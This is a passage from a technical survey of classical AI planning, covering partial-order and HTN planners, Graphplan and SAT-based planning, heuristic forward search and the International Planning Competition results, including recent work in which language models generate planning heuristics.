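Ten steps that don't affect one another can go in 3,628,800 different orders, and a partial-order planner represents them all with one plan. For years researchers assumed that this made partial-order planners faster. Minton, Bresina and Drummond tested the assumption in *Total-Order and Partial-Order Planning*, using two planners that differed only in how they ordered a new step. One placed it at a definite point in a sequence, while the other ordered it only relative to steps with which it interacted.

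Minton and colleagues proved that a partial-order planner's search tree is never larger than a total-order planner's and can be exponentially smaller, while the extra work per plan grows only polynomially. A smaller tree doesn't guarantee a faster search. On 44 random blocks problems, the partial-order planner did better with depth-first search, which follows one branch to the end before trying the next, but the difference disappeared when both planners followed random branches instead. They suggest that this is because solutions cluster in parts of the tree. A depth-first search that enters a region without solutions has to search all of it, and that region is larger in the total-order planner's tree, which contains every ordering of the steps.

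Sacerdoti had also argued for delaying decisions because the planner can then make them with more information. Minton and colleagues showed that this advantage exists in principle, then measured it by giving both planners a rule of thumb, which was to prefer the ordering that leaves the fewest preconditions unmet. On problems with six-step solutions, the rule improved the partial-order planner by 88 per cent and the total-order planner by 87 per cent, so delay brought no visible extra benefit. The total-order planner with the rule even beat the partial-order planner without it. These experiments cover only one rule and one domain, the blocks world, but that domain had inspired partial-order planning. A planner modelled on TWEAK, which delays decisions further by leaving even interacting steps unordered, sometimes searched more plans than the total-order planner, because its partial plans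 overlapped and it examined the same sequences repeatedly.

Partial-order planning lost ground in the late 1990s partly because it depends on good guidance. Planning graphs and satisfiability solvers had begun to handle much larger problems, and planners that searched forward through states with automatically computed heuristics followed. A forward planner always has a complete state from which to estimate the remaining distance to the goal. Good estimates are harder to compute for a half-finished partial-order plan because it doesn't correspond to any one state. Whether block A is clear at some step, for example, may depend on an ordering the planner hasn't chosen yet.

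Partial orders remained useful when someone had to schedule or carry out the plan. Tate wanted NONLIN to produce project networks, the charts of jobs and their required order that managers use to set dates and assign workers. Every unnecessary ordering in such a chart rules out schedules that would have worked. His review lists NONLIN among the planners applied to house building and turbine overhaul, and DEVISER, a similar planner that added time limits, among those applied to the Voyager spacecraft. Minton and colleagues considered this a weak argument for searching with partial orders, because a program can find a sequence first and then quickly remove the unnecessary orderings. But this quick method stops when it can remove no more orderings, which doesn't guarantee the fewest possible, and finding the fewest is NP-hard.

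### Tasks and methods

NOAH and NONLIN also planned at several levels of detail. In Tate's house-building example, the job "decorate" expands into six smaller ones, including plastering, laying floors, painting and varnishing. Plastering must come before the finished flooring, and painting before varnishing. The description also lists conditions that other jobs must meet, such as having the rough plumbing installed before plastering begins.

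In *hierarchical task network* (HTN) planning, the user gives the planner a *task* to perform instead of a goal to reach. The domain model has ordinary actions, which carry out primitive tasks, and *methods*, which describe how to break a larger task into smaller ones under certain conditions. The planner applies methods until only actions remain. If it cannot continue, it goes back and tries another method.

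Take the delivery job from the mail room again, with one gripper and a closed office door. Suppose an engineer writes two methods for "deliver parcel":

- If the door is open, go to the parcel, pick it up, go to the office and put it down.
- If the door is closed, go to the corridor, open the door, then deliver the parcel.

Another set of methods turns "go to" into single drives between neighbouring rooms, or into nothing if the robot is already there. The planner then produces this expansion:

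```
deliver parcel                        (door closed)
    go to corridor
        drive from mail room to corridor
    open door
    deliver parcel                    (door open)
        go to mail room
            drive from corridor to mail room
        pick up parcel
        go to office
            drive from mail room to corridor
            drive from corridor to office
        put down parcel
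```

Reading only the actions from top to bottom gives one of the two shortest plans. The planner can't find the other, in which the robot carries the parcel to the closed door and sets it down in the corridor, because no method describes that. The missing method can also leave the planner with no plan at all. Suppose the robot starts in the corridor, holding the parcel, with the door closed. The method for an open door doesn't apply, and the one for a closed door requires an empty gripper. A classical planner would find a five-action plan that starts with putting the parcel down.

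The best-known HTN planner is SHOP2, from the University of Maryland. It plans tasks in the order the agent will perform them, so it always has the exact current state. *SHOP2* (Nau, Au and colleagues, 2003) shows why this helps, using an example with two packages to deliver and two trucks. The deliveries may interleave, so both could end up assigned to the same truck. SHOP2 avoids this because, after finding that truck 1 is available, it immediately expands that branch down to the action that reserves the truck. Only truck 2 is left when it plans the second delivery. Having the exact state also lets SHOP2 do arithmetic and call outside programs, for example to find the shortest route on a map.

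### An undecidable problem that engineers like

Methods can express sets of plans that classical actions can't. For example, a task "explore" might have two methods, one that does nothing and one that steps forward, performs "explore" again, and steps back. The resulting plans have any number of steps forward followed by the same number of steps back. A classical problem can't have exactly these plans as its solutions, because its finite set of facts can represent counts only up to a fixed limit.

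Kutluhan Erol, James Hendler and Dana Nau proved in the 1990s that, in general, no algorithm can decide whether an HTN problem has a solution. Their proof treats methods as grammar rules, so that expanding a task generates a string of symbols. Two tasks, each with its own grammar, run side by side, and preconditions force them to produce the same symbols in turn. A plan exists exactly when the two grammars share a string, and no algorithm can decide this for every pair of grammars. Nau and colleagues note that the problem remains undecidable even if tasks have no arguments. With a finite set of facts, it becomes decidable if every method puts its subtasks in a fixed order, because tasks can then no longer interleave.

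This matters little to someone who writes sensible methods for one application. Engineers like HTN planning because methods resemble the standard operating procedures that organisations already have. Nau and colleagues found it fairly easy to write one transport domain with methods, but translating it into PDDL for other competitors took several months. They list applications to production lines, evacuations and spacecraft. An early relative of SHOP2 helped the program Bridge Baron win the 1997 computer bridge championship, and video-game developers also adopted HTN planning.

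In the 2002 planning competition, SHOP2 solved 899 of the 904 problems it attempted. TLPlan, which relied on hand-written rules about which states to avoid, solved 894. The fully automatic planners, which received only the actions, solved several hundred fewer.

But the competition results also reflect the work of the people who wrote the methods and rules, who had already done much of the planning. Long and Fox (2003), in *The 3rd International Planning Competition*, observed of one rule-based entrant that good rules can leave virtually no search to do. Nau and colleagues acknowledge that they put "a great deal of effort" into their methods, and it is easy to make mistakes in such work. At the competition two years earlier, the judges disqualified SHOP2's predecessor from two domains because its developers had made errors when describing them by hand.

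Nilsson and Fikes reported that STRIPS met the same objection. Some colleagues saw no value in chaining actions automatically when a programmer could easily write the procedures by hand. They replied that any stock of procedures is finite, and that a planner can handle tasks just beyond it. HTN planners keep part of this advantage, because one set of methods serves every problem in a domain and the planner still chooses among methods and coordinates the tasks. But they lose some of the ability to handle unforeseen situations, as the robot in the corridor shows.

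### Heuristics written by language models

Methods narrow the search but don't always eliminate it. The winner of the 2020 competition's HTN track used no heuristic, but in 2023, planners built on the PANDA system's heuristics won every track in which methods fix the order of their subtasks. In *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues (2026) had language models write HTN heuristics as Python programs. Each program estimates the number of remaining actions from the current state and the pending tasks.

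The researchers gave nine models the domain description, its smallest and largest problems, and a sample heuristic from another domain. Each model wrote a batch of candidate heuristics, which the researchers tried on the smallest problem. A faulty heuristic could slow the search but couldn't produce an invalid plan, because the planner checked every step.

The test set had 180 problems from seven domains. The generated heuristics solved 143 of them when the model and search algorithm for each domain were chosen in advance. Two standard heuristics in the same planner solved 132 and 130, even though Meneguzzi and colleagues counted their best result from three search algorithms on each problem. The count of 143 also relies on some hindsight, because it uses the best of the chosen model's candidates on each problem. Choosing the best model and algorithm in hindsight too raises the total to 155,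 compared with 153 for PANDA's best configuration.

The gains were largest where the work a task requires depends on the state. One of the standard heuristics rates each pending task by the method that requires the least work, which is often the one for a task that is already done. In a cocktail-mixing domain, the best generated heuristics typically examined a fiftieth as many nodes as this one. In a version of the Tower of Hanoi, at most one method applies in any state, so a better heuristic could improve the search very little. Only 482 of the 928 candidate programs solved any problem, and two of the models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, produced no working heuristic in five of the six domains where the researchers tried them. Most of the rejected programs had simple interface errors, such as requiring an argument that the planner didn't supply. The language models wrote only the heuristics, and the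 people who built the benchmark domains wrote the methods.

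## Planning graphs and planning as logical satisfiability

Task hierarchies reduce search because people have already written down how to do each task. In the mid-1990s, two planners, Graphplan and SATPLAN, greatly reduced search without such instructions. Both look for a plan that fits within a fixed number of time steps and add steps if there is none. They allow several actions in the same step if the actions don't interfere with one another.

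In one example, truck 1 and package 1 start in city A, truck 2 and package 2 start in city B, and the goal is to swap the packages. Each truck can carry only its own package, so it has to load, drive and unload. The trucks' actions don't interfere with each other, so they can happen at the same time, and all six fit into three steps.

### Layers of facts and actions

*Fast Planning Through Planning Graph Analysis* (Blum and Furst, 1997) describes Graphplan in full. Graphplan begins by building a planning graph. Layer 0 contains the facts of the initial state. Step 1 contains every action whose preconditions appear in layer 0, and layer 1 contains every fact that those actions add. Each fact also has a "do nothing" action, which requires that fact and adds it again, so once a fact appears, it stays in all later layers. A layer therefore lists the facts that might be true by then, not the facts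 of a single state. Layer 1, for example, already lists truck 1 in both cities.

To recover some of the lost information, Graphplan marks pairs that can't occur together as mutually exclusive, using three rules:

- Two actions are exclusive if one deletes a precondition or an add effect of the other.
- Two actions are also exclusive if a precondition of one is exclusive with a precondition of the other in the layer before.
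- Two facts are exclusive if every action that adds one is exclusive with every action that adds the other.

An action enters the graph only when all its preconditions are present and no two of them are exclusive. For truck 1 and its package, the graph grows like this (truck 2 mirrors it):

| Part of the graph | What is new |
|---|---|
| Layer 0 | truck in A, package in A |
| Step 1 | load in A, drive to B |
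| Layer 1 | package in truck, truck in B |
| Step 2 | unload in A, drive back to A |
| Layer 2 | no new facts |
| Step 3 | unload in B |
| Layer 3 | package in B |

Unloading in B requires "package in truck" and "truck in B". Both facts are in layer 1, but they are exclusive by the third rule, so the action is missing from step 2. The only way to get the package into the truck in step 1 is to load it, and the only way to get the truck to B is to drive it. Driving deletes "truck in A", which loading requires, so these two actions are exclusive by the first rule. By layer 2 the facts are no longer exclusive, because the package can stay in the truck (a "do nothing" action) while the truck drives.

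Both goals appear in layer 3 without being exclusive, so Graphplan starts working backwards to extract a plan. For each goal, it picks an action in the last step that adds the goal and is not exclusive with those already picked. The preconditions of these actions become the goals for the layer before. Here it must pick the two unloading actions, which require each package to be in its truck and each truck to be at its destination. In step 2, truck 1 could drive to B or already be there, and its package could be loaded or already be inside. Three of these four combinations contain exclusive actions, which leaves driving with the package on board. Loading is then the only choice in step 1. The finished plan loads both trucks, drives both and unloads both, and the two actions in each step can go in either order.

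With ten trucks and ten packages, the problem has more than 60 million states, but the graph is only five times as large as for two. In general, the graph's size grows polynomially with the number of objects and steps, as long as the number of variables per action schema stays fixed. Extracting a plan can still take exponential time. If extraction fails, Graphplan adds another step and tries again, recording the sets of goals it has found to be unreachable by a given layer.

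Blum and Furst compared Graphplan with Prodigy, a total-order planner, and UCPOP, a partial-order planner. In one problem, a driver has to change a flat tyre and put the tools away, which takes 19 actions in 12 steps. Graphplan found a plan in 1.1 to 1.3 seconds, depending on the order of the goals. The other two found no plan within ten minutes when the goals were in the standard order, although they did much better with some other orders. The times are hard to compare exactly because Graphplan was written in C, while the other two were written in Lisp and ran on a faster machine, but these differences can hardly explain such a large gap.

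Blum and Furst attribute most of Graphplan's speed to the exclusions, and it does badly on problems where they rule out little. Suppose a traveller has to visit ten cities, all directly connected. After two steps no two "visited" facts are exclusive, since the traveller could have reached any two cities by then. Graphplan therefore starts searching for a plan far too early and fails at one plan length after another.

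### Turning a plan into a formula

In 1992, Henry Kautz and Bart Selman proposed using a satisfiability (SAT) solver to search for plans. A SAT solver takes a logical formula and looks for true or false values for its variables that make the whole formula true. The formula is a list of *clauses*, each joining variables or their negations with "or", and all the clauses must be true.

SATPLAN first fixes a *horizon*, the number of steps. It creates one variable for each fact at each time point and one for each action at each step. The two-truck problem has ten facts and 12 possible actions, so a horizon of three gives 40 fact variables and 36 action variables. Ten clauses state which facts are true or false at time 0, and two state the goals at time 3. The rest describe the actions. These are the clauses for truck 1 driving from A to B in step 2, which leads from time 1 to time 2:

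```
precondition   not drive(2)  or  truck-in-A(1)
effects        not drive(2)  or  truck-in-B(2)
               not drive(2)  or  not truck-in-A(2)
conflicts      not drive(2)  or  not load-in-A(2)
               not drive(2)  or  not unload-in-A(2)
               not drive(2)  or  not drive-back(2)
persistence    not truck-in-A(1)  or  truck-in-A(2)  or  drive(2)
               truck-in-B(1)  or  not truck-in-B(2)  or  drive(2)
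```

The first clause means that if the truck drives in step 2, it must be in A at time 1. The last two mean that the truck can't leave A or arrive in B without driving.

Persistence raises the frame problem again, but it can be encoded more compactly than with Green's frame axioms. Each fact needs only two clauses per step, one listing the actions that could have made it true and one listing those that could have made it false. Axioms like Green's would also rule out parallel actions. If driving truck 1 implied that truck 2 stays where it is, the two trucks could never drive at the same time.

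No assignment satisfies the formula with a horizon of one or two. With a horizon of three, the solver finds a satisfying assignment, and the action variables that are true in it give the plan. The solver doesn't distinguish goals or actions from the rest of the formula and can fix the variables in any order, so it doesn't have to work forwards or backwards.

### The speed gains of 1996

The idea drew little interest until Kautz and Selman (1996) tested it on problems that were hard for planners of the time. They used two solvers, Tableau and Walksat. Tableau searches systematically and backtracks from dead ends. Walksat starts from a random assignment, picks a false clause, and flips one of its variables, usually the one that makes the fewest other clauses false. It repeats this until every clause is true or it reaches a limit.

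They also used two kinds of formula. A program derived one kind from Graphplan's planning graph, and Kautz and Selman wrote the other by hand for each domain. They stopped any run that took more than ten hours:

| Problem | Steps (actions) | Graphplan | Walksat, derived formula | Walksat, handwritten formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets | 7 (34) | 520 s | 4.7 s | 0.1 s |
| Logistics | 13 (65) | no plan | 240 s | 1.9 s |
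| Blocks, smaller | 9 (18) | 27,115 s | formula too large | 22 s |
| Blocks, larger | 18 (36) | no plan | formula too large | 937 s |

The larger blocks problem has 19 blocks. Simply moving blocks to the table and rebuilding the towers would take 58 actions, but Walksat found a plan with 36, the fewest possible.

On the rocket problem, replacing Graphplan's search with Walksat made the planner about 110 times faster, and using the handwritten formula made it nearly 50 times faster again. The second gain depended on experts to design the formula. For the blocks world and logistics, Kautz and Selman replaced each variable that had many arguments with several simpler ones. The logistics formula also had no action variables. Its clauses related each state directly to the next, and the program recovered the actions afterwards. However, Graphplan scaled better than either solver on an artificial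 domain designed to test the ordering of actions.

### Proving that there is no plan

Walksat can't show that a formula has no solution, so Kautz and Selman needed a systematic program to prove that their plans were the shortest. For the larger blocks problem, Tableau proved that 17 steps are too few, although it couldn't find the 18-step plan itself. No program could prove directly that the logistics problem needs 13 steps. They proved it indirectly by using Graphplan to show that part of the problem already needs that many.

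A proof of this kind covers only one horizon, so SATPLAN's basic loop keeps lengthening the horizon if a problem has no plan of any length. Graphplan can stop because the layers of its graph eventually become identical. If a goal is missing at that point, or two goals are still mutually exclusive, no plan exists. Graphplan recognised an unsolvable version of the monkey-and-bananas puzzle this way after seven steps, without any search.

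Exclusions between pairs can't rule out every impossible goal. If the goal is to have A on B, B on C and C on A, any two of the three facts are compatible, but all three can't hold at once. Graphplan then continues until its record of unreachable goal sets, at the layer where the graph stopped changing, stops growing from one attempt to the next. Blum and Furst proved that this happens exactly when there is no plan, but the record may become exponentially large first.

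### Long plans and large formulas

SATPLAN's formula contains a copy of the action clauses for every step of the plan, so a problem with exponentially long plans needs an exponentially long formula. The Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks would need over a million copies, one for each move. This growth is why SATPLAN can translate planning, which is PSPACE-complete, into satisfiability, which is only NP-complete.

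Network migrations show the same effect in practice. When an operator changes the routing on many devices, updating them in a bad order can send traffic in circles. Wang, Zhang and Mahajan (2026), in *Configuration Migration Planning through Decoupled Modeling and Searching*, describe a content provider whose experienced staff took a month to plan one such change. Their system, Smoothie, passes these problems to different planners. One is a version of the SATPLAN loop that uses an SMT solver, a satisfiability solver extended to handle richer data such as numbers. This planner groups updates into steps so that the updates within each step can be applied safely in any order.

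This planner found the shortest parallel plan in less than a minute on all but seven problems, where it ran out of time. None of the plans had more than three steps, even though some contained thousands of updates. When Wang and colleagues required plans to make one update at a time, the planner took around 1,000 seconds on some complex problems and ran out of time on others, because each update needed its own copy of the clauses. Fast Downward, a widely used heuristic search planner, solved each of these problems in under a second.

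Later SAT planners shortened their formulas by relaxing the rules for parallel steps. *Planning and SAT* (Rintanen, 2021) gives the example of nesting four Russian dolls. Putting the first doll into the second, the second into the third and the third into the fourth works only in that order, so Graphplan's rules require three steps. If a step may contain any set of actions that works in at least one order, one step is enough.

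Satisfiability-based planners also stopped trying horizons strictly one after another. Jussi Rintanen's overview *Planning as Satisfiability* describes running solvers for horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on at the same time. The planner can then find a longer plan without first proving that every shorter horizon fails. It no longer guarantees the fewest steps, but this often matters little because a plan with fewer steps can still contain more actions or take longer to carry out.

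Grounding is the other source of large formulas. In *Deconstructing Planning as Satisfiability*, Kautz (2006) called the need to write out the whole formula in advance the approach's most fundamental limitation. One remedy, already used in the handwritten formulas of the 1990s, replaces the variable for each ground move with separate variables for the block, its origin and its destination. For 100 blocks, this reduces the number of move variables per step from 990,000 to about 300. It also sacrifices some parallelism, because one set of these variables can describe only one move at a time.

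### Where satisfiability still competes

SAT planners have fallen behind and recovered before. Blackbox, which combined planning graphs with SAT solvers, was comparable to the best entrants in the 1998 planning competition but did very badly in 2000, after heuristic search had arrived. In 2004 a new version of SATPLAN won the optimal planning track by a wide margin without any new encoding. Kautz attributed the win partly to harder competition problems and partly to better solvers. Two solvers from 1997 failed on an airport problem with 13.8 million clauses. A solver from 2001 took 847 seconds, and one from 2004 took 13 seconds on the same kind of processor.

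Whether SAT planners or heuristic search planners do better still depends largely on the choice of problems. Rintanen, who developed the SAT planner Madagascar, reports that it solved 599 of 1,920 graph problems within five minutes each, while LAMA, the best of the heuristic search planners tested, solved 291. Other researchers had translated these problems, such as colouring a map, into planning problems. Even finding any plan for them is a hard combinatorial puzzle, which suits a SAT solver.

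Satisfiability has its clearest recent lead over search in finding shortest plans for problems that are hard to ground. Filipe and Behnke tested planners on 882 such problems. Their best encoding, which uses separate variables for the arguments of actions, solved 463, the earlier SAT planner LiSAT solved 427, and the best search planner solved 220. Madagascar, a SAT planner that fully grounds each problem, solved at most 102, so satisfiability helps here only when it avoids full grounding.

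When any valid plan was acceptable, the search planner Powerlifted solved 742 problems and the new encoding solved 593. One domain with 312 problems accounts for this gap, and without it the encoding would lead 516 to 456. Powerlifted still solved a slightly higher share of problems in the average domain.

Researchers can also use a formula to answer questions that a search for one plan can't, such as how many plans exist. *Counting and Reasoning with Plans* (2025) uses an encoding in which each satisfying assignment corresponds to exactly one plan up to a given length, so counting the assignments also counts the plans.

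### What remained of the planning graph

A Graphplan exclusion such as "truck 1 is never in A and B at once" holds in every state the trucks can reach. Rintanen notes that adding exclusions of this kind as clauses can speed up a SAT solver enormously, and planners can now find them directly, without Graphplan's search.

The layers proved even more useful for measuring distance. A graph with *t* steps contains every plan with *t* steps, so if layer 3 is the first in which all the goals appear and no two exclude each other, no plan has fewer than three steps. A search planner can build such a graph from any state to estimate its distance from the goal. For the two trucks, the estimate equals the number of steps but only half the number of actions.

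Marking the exclusions takes most of the time spent building the graph. A planner can avoid this by ignoring delete effects, as many later heuristics do. Driving no longer removes the truck from A, so loading and driving can share step 1, unloading moves up to step 2, and the goals appear in layer 2 instead of layer 3. The estimate is weaker, but a planner can compute it quickly enough to use it for thousands of states.

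## Heuristic search: how modern classical planners find plans

Since about 2000, most classical planners have searched forward from the initial state. For each state they reach, these planners estimate the distance to the goal, using only the PDDL files and no help from the user. Nilsson and Fikes had decided against searching forward because they expected a robot to have too many actions to choose from.

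### Two ways to search forward

A forward search keeps a list of states it has reached but not yet explored, beginning with the initial state. At each step it takes a state off the list and *expands* it, which means applying every applicable action and adding the resulting states to the list. It stops when it takes a goal state off the list. A heuristic *h*(*s*), the estimated cost from state *s* to the goal, determines which state comes next:

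- *Greedy best-first search* takes the state with the lowest *h*(*s*) and ignores the cost of getting there. Most satisficing planners use some version of it.
- *A\** takes the state with the lowest *g*(*s*) + *h*(*s*), where *g*(*s*) is the cost of the cheapest known path to *s*. Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael, all members of the Shakey team, published it in 1968.

A\* returns an optimal plan if the heuristic is admissible, meaning that it never overestimates the remaining cost. Suppose A\* were about to return a plan of cost 12 when one of cost 10 exists. Some state on the cost-10 plan must still be on the list, reached at its lowest possible cost. Since the heuristic doesn't overestimate the remaining cost, *g* + *h* for that state is at most 10, so A\* would have taken it off the list before a goal state with a value of 12.

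This guarantee takes a lot of computation, because A\* has to examine every state that might still lie on a better plan, while greedy search can ignore most of them.

### Ignoring what actions delete

The most widely used estimates come from a simplified problem in which actions add facts but never delete any. Every real plan also works in this *relaxed* problem, so the shortest relaxed plan is never longer than the shortest real one. The length of the shortest relaxed plan is therefore an admissible heuristic, but Bylander proved that computing it is NP-hard, so most planners approximate it.

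One approach is to estimate the cost of each fact separately. A fact that is already true costs nothing. Any other fact costs one more than the preconditions of the action that adds it most cheaply. For the three blocks, with C on A at the start, this gives:

| Fact | Cheapest action that adds it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A clear | unstack C from A | 1 |
| holding B | pick up B | 1 |
| holding A | pick up A | 2 |
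| B on C | stack B on C | 2 |
| A on B | stack A on B | 3 |

When an action or a goal needs several facts, the *max* estimate uses the highest of their costs, while the *additive* estimate uses the sum. Each action in the table has at most one precondition that is false at the start, so both estimates give the same costs for single facts. They differ on the goal, "A on B" and "B on C", for which the max estimate is 3 and the additive estimate is 3 + 2 = 5.

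The shortest relaxed plan also has five actions: unstack C from A, pick up A, stack A on B, pick up B, stack B on C. The shortest real plan has six. The relaxed plan omits "put down C" because unstacking C no longer deletes the fact that the hand is empty, so the robot can pick up A while still holding C.

The max estimate is admissible, since any plan has to achieve the hardest fact. The additive estimate isn't, because it can count the same action twice. *The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2001) gives an example with two goals. Each goal takes one action, and both actions need the same precondition, which takes one more action to achieve. The additive estimate is four, but three actions are enough.

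Greedy search doesn't need an admissible heuristic, and it does much better with the additive estimate than with the max estimate. *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (Gestrin and Seipp, 2026) compares heuristics on 720 competition problems. Greedy best-first search solved 352 with the additive estimate, 153 with the max estimate, and 116 with no guidance.

### HSP, FF, Fast Downward and LAMA

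HSP, by Blai Bonet and Héctor Geffner, used the additive estimate in the 1998 planning competition. At the 2000 competition, Jörg Hoffmann's FF (Fast-Forward) outperformed every other fully automatic planner. FF builds a planning graph without deletions, extracts a relaxed plan from it, and counts the plan's actions instead of adding up costs. No two actions exclude each other in such a graph, so Graphplan's backward search finds the plan in polynomial time without backtracking. In the example with two goals, FF counts the shared action once and gets the correct answer, three. But its relaxed plan isn't always the shortest, so its estimate can also be too high.

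FF also uses the relaxed plan to choose which actions to consider next. It calls an action *helpful* if the action adds a fact that the relaxed plan needs after its first step, and it normally ignores all other actions. For example, if A, B and C are on the table among a hundred other blocks, only picking up A and picking up B are helpful.

FF's search method is *enforced hill-climbing*. *The Metric-FF Planning System* (2003) describes how the planner searches outwards from the current state until it finds one with a strictly lower estimate, then moves there and repeats, never reconsidering the move. This is fast but can commit the planner to a bad move, even with three blocks. In the initial state, the shortest relaxed plan has five actions, and it still has five after the robot unstacks C, the correct first move. If the robot picks up B instead, the shortest relaxed plan has only four,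 because the robot can put B on C right away and then, in the relaxed problem, still take C off A. Enforced hill-climbing therefore commits to picking up B. The robot then has to put B down again, so the plan has at least eight actions instead of six. In other problems, such a commitment can lead to a dead end, a state from which no plan reaches the goal. FF then starts again with a complete best-first search.

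Malte Helmert's Fast Downward, which entered the competition in 2004, describes states with variables that can each take several values. The delivery job needs only three variables, one each for the robot's location, the parcel's location and the state of the door. Fast Downward also analyses which variables depend on which others. Moving the parcel depends on where the robot is, and driving into the office depends on the door. Its original heuristic used these dependencies to estimate the cost of changing each goal variable. Many later planners, including LAMA and Scorpion, build on its code.

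LAMA, by Silvia Richter and Matthias Westphal, won the satisficing track in 2008 and, in a newer version, in 2011. It combines FF's heuristic with *landmarks*, facts that every plan must make true at some point. For the three blocks, six landmarks are false at the start: "holding C", "A clear", "holding A", "holding B", "B on C" and "A on B". Unstacking C achieves two, leaving four, while picking up B leaves five. The landmark count therefore favours the right first move, although the relaxed plan favours the wrong one. LAMA keeps a separate list of states for each heuristic and switches between the lists, so one heuristic can guide the search where the other is misleading. It also counts landmarks that it has reached but will need again.

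Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues (2026), in *Planner Museum*, measured the progress since 1998 by running 29 old and new planners on the same machines. They used 42 domains from past competitions, with problems scaled up to challenge modern planners, and allowed 30 minutes per problem:

| Planner | Competition | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| HSP | 1998 | 37 |
| FF | 2000 | 537 |
| Fast Downward | 2004 | 379 |
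| LAMA | 2008 | 644 |
| LAMA, new version | 2011 | 781 |
| Saarplan | 2018 | 926 |
| Levitron | 2023 | 953 |

No planner released before 2008 solved more problems than FF. HSP's low count is probably weak evidence against its additive estimate. Gestrin and Seipp tested both planners' estimates in the same modern planner, which solved 352 problems with the additive estimate and 350 with FF's relaxed plans. Much of FF's advantage over HSP must therefore come from its search method, its use of helpful actions and its code.

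Newer planners aren't better in every domain. System R, a planner from 2000, solved all 30 problems in Scanalyzer, a domain from 2008, while almost no other planner solved more than 20.

### Where ignoring deletions misleads

In the Spanner domain, a worker walks along a one-way corridor to a gate with loose nuts. Spanners lie along the way, and each can tighten only one nut. Suppose the gate is four steps away and has three loose nuts, with one spanner at each of the three stops in between. The worker must collect all three spanners to succeed, which takes ten actions in total, made up of four steps, three pickups and three tightenings.

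In the relaxed problem, a used spanner remains usable, so one is enough and the estimate is eight. When the worker, carrying the first spanner, reaches the second, the estimate is five. Picking up the second spanner leaves it at five, while walking past lowers it to four. Greedy search therefore makes the worker walk past, and at the gate the estimate is three although the goal can no longer be reached. The search then has to backtrack and try other combinations of pickups, whose number grows exponentially with the number of spanners.

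*Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) found that greedy search with FF's heuristic solved 30 of 90 Spanner problems, no more than blind search. The same difficulty affects any domain where the agent uses up something it can't replace, such as fuel or money.

### Finding the cheapest plan

Optimal planners need heuristics that are both admissible and informative. One method is to solve a smaller version of the problem exactly. The planner picks a few state variables, called a *pattern*, and ignores the others. It then computes the goal distance of every state in this smaller problem and stores the distances in a table, the *pattern database*, so that it only has to look them up during the search.

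For the delivery job, a pattern with the robot and the parcel but not the door has 12 states. The table gives a distance of four for the initial state: pick up the parcel, drive to the corridor, drive to the office, put the parcel down. The true distance is seven because the door is closed. Adding the door to the pattern would give the correct distance, but the table would then cover the whole problem. Tables grow exponentially with the number of variables in the pattern, so planners use many small patterns instead of one large one.

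Estimates from different patterns must be combined with care. Suppose the door is open, two parcels are in the mail room, and the robot has a trolley that can hold both. It can deliver them in six actions: two pickups, two drives and two put-downs. For each parcel, a pattern containing the robot and that parcel gives an estimate of four. Taking the higher estimate gives only four, but adding them gives eight, which is too high because it counts the drives twice.

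*Cost partitioning* solves this by dividing each action's cost among the patterns. If the first parcel's pattern gets the full cost of the drives, they are free in the second parcel's pattern. The estimates are then four and two, which add up to exactly six. The sum is admissible as long as the shares of each action's cost add up to no more than its real cost. *Saturated* cost partitioning chooses the shares greedily. It takes the patterns in order, gives each one only as much cost as it needs to keep its estimates, and passes the rest to the next. *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (Phung, Drexler and colleagues, 2026) ranks it among the strongest ways to combine such estimates. Jendrik Seipp's planner Scorpion uses it with A\*.

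### The planning competitions

The International Planning Competition has taken place every few years since 1998. *The 2023 International Planning Competition* (Taitler, Alford and colleagues, 2024) describes its largest edition, which had five tracks, for classical planning, numeric planning, task hierarchies, learning, and uncertain outcomes. In the classical track, 23 teams submitted the source code for 65 entries. The organisers ran each planner with 8 gigabytes of memory on problems from seven new domains.

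The classical track had three parts, each with its own scoring:

| Part | Time limit | Score for a solved problem | Winner in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 30 minutes | 1 | Ragnarok |
| Satisficing | 30 minutes | cost of a reference plan divided by cost of the plan found | Scorpion Maidu and Levitron |
| Agile | 5 minutes | 1 within a second, falling to 0 at the limit | DecStar |

The agile score falls with the logarithm of the time, so a planner that takes 17 seconds gets about half a point.

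Ragnarok solved 77 problems optimally. The organisers' baseline, a search with no guidance, solved 50, about as many as the median entrant. Half of the entrants had poor or no support for conditional effects, so they lost most of the points in one domain. The organisers also ran the 2011 version of LAMA as a baseline. No entrant beat it in the agile part, and only three did in the satisficing part.

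Ragnarok, Scorpion Maidu and Levitron are *portfolios*, which divide the available time among several planning methods. A portfolio usually beats each of its components because different methods suit different domains. Critics object that a portfolio can win mainly because of one component that someone else wrote, and that its success is harder to explain. The organisers allowed portfolios because they found no clear boundary between them and other planners. LAMA, for instance, uses several searches and heuristics but usually isn't counted as a portfolio.

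The International Planning Competition (2026) included optimal, satisficing and agile tracks for planning with numbers, again on domains hidden from the entrants. The organisers presented the results at ICAPS (2026) in Dublin. One entrant, Heidelberg University's *Count Downward*, extends pattern databases to numeric variables.

### Did the benchmarks push planners towards puzzles?

One objection to this way of measuring progress is that planners improve at whatever the competitions test, which is often puzzles. Four of the seven classical domains in 2023 came from puzzles or board games, including Rubik's Cube, although the organisers had wanted problems of practical interest. Hoffmann and Nebel acknowledged that they made design decisions by testing FF on eight common benchmark domains, which biased the planner towards those domains. At worst, developers can write knowledge of particular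 domains into a planner. Lequen and colleagues inspected the source code of SGPlan, a 2008 entrant, and confirmed that it contained such knowledge.

Hoffmann and Nebel reply that no planner can be efficient on every problem, because planning is PSPACE-complete. A useful planner has to exploit some kind of structure. They looked for that structure in the benchmarks, where a program can almost always find some plan in polynomial time.

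The results on later domains suggest that this structure isn't limited to the problems used in development. FF, which dates from 2000, solved 119 of Lequen and colleagues' problems from domains introduced in 2008, while the 2008 version of LAMA solved 118. On the domains from 2014, however, FF solved only 15, while the 2011 version of LAMA solved 67. Fast Downward also did well on Wang and colleagues' network migrations, a task it wasn't designed for, which is some evidence from practice.

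But every competition domain has already been written in PDDL, so high scores show that a planner can handle such problems but don't show how many real problems fit the language. Taitler and colleagues themselves warn that the domains are not representative of all possible tasks.

### Heuristics written by language models

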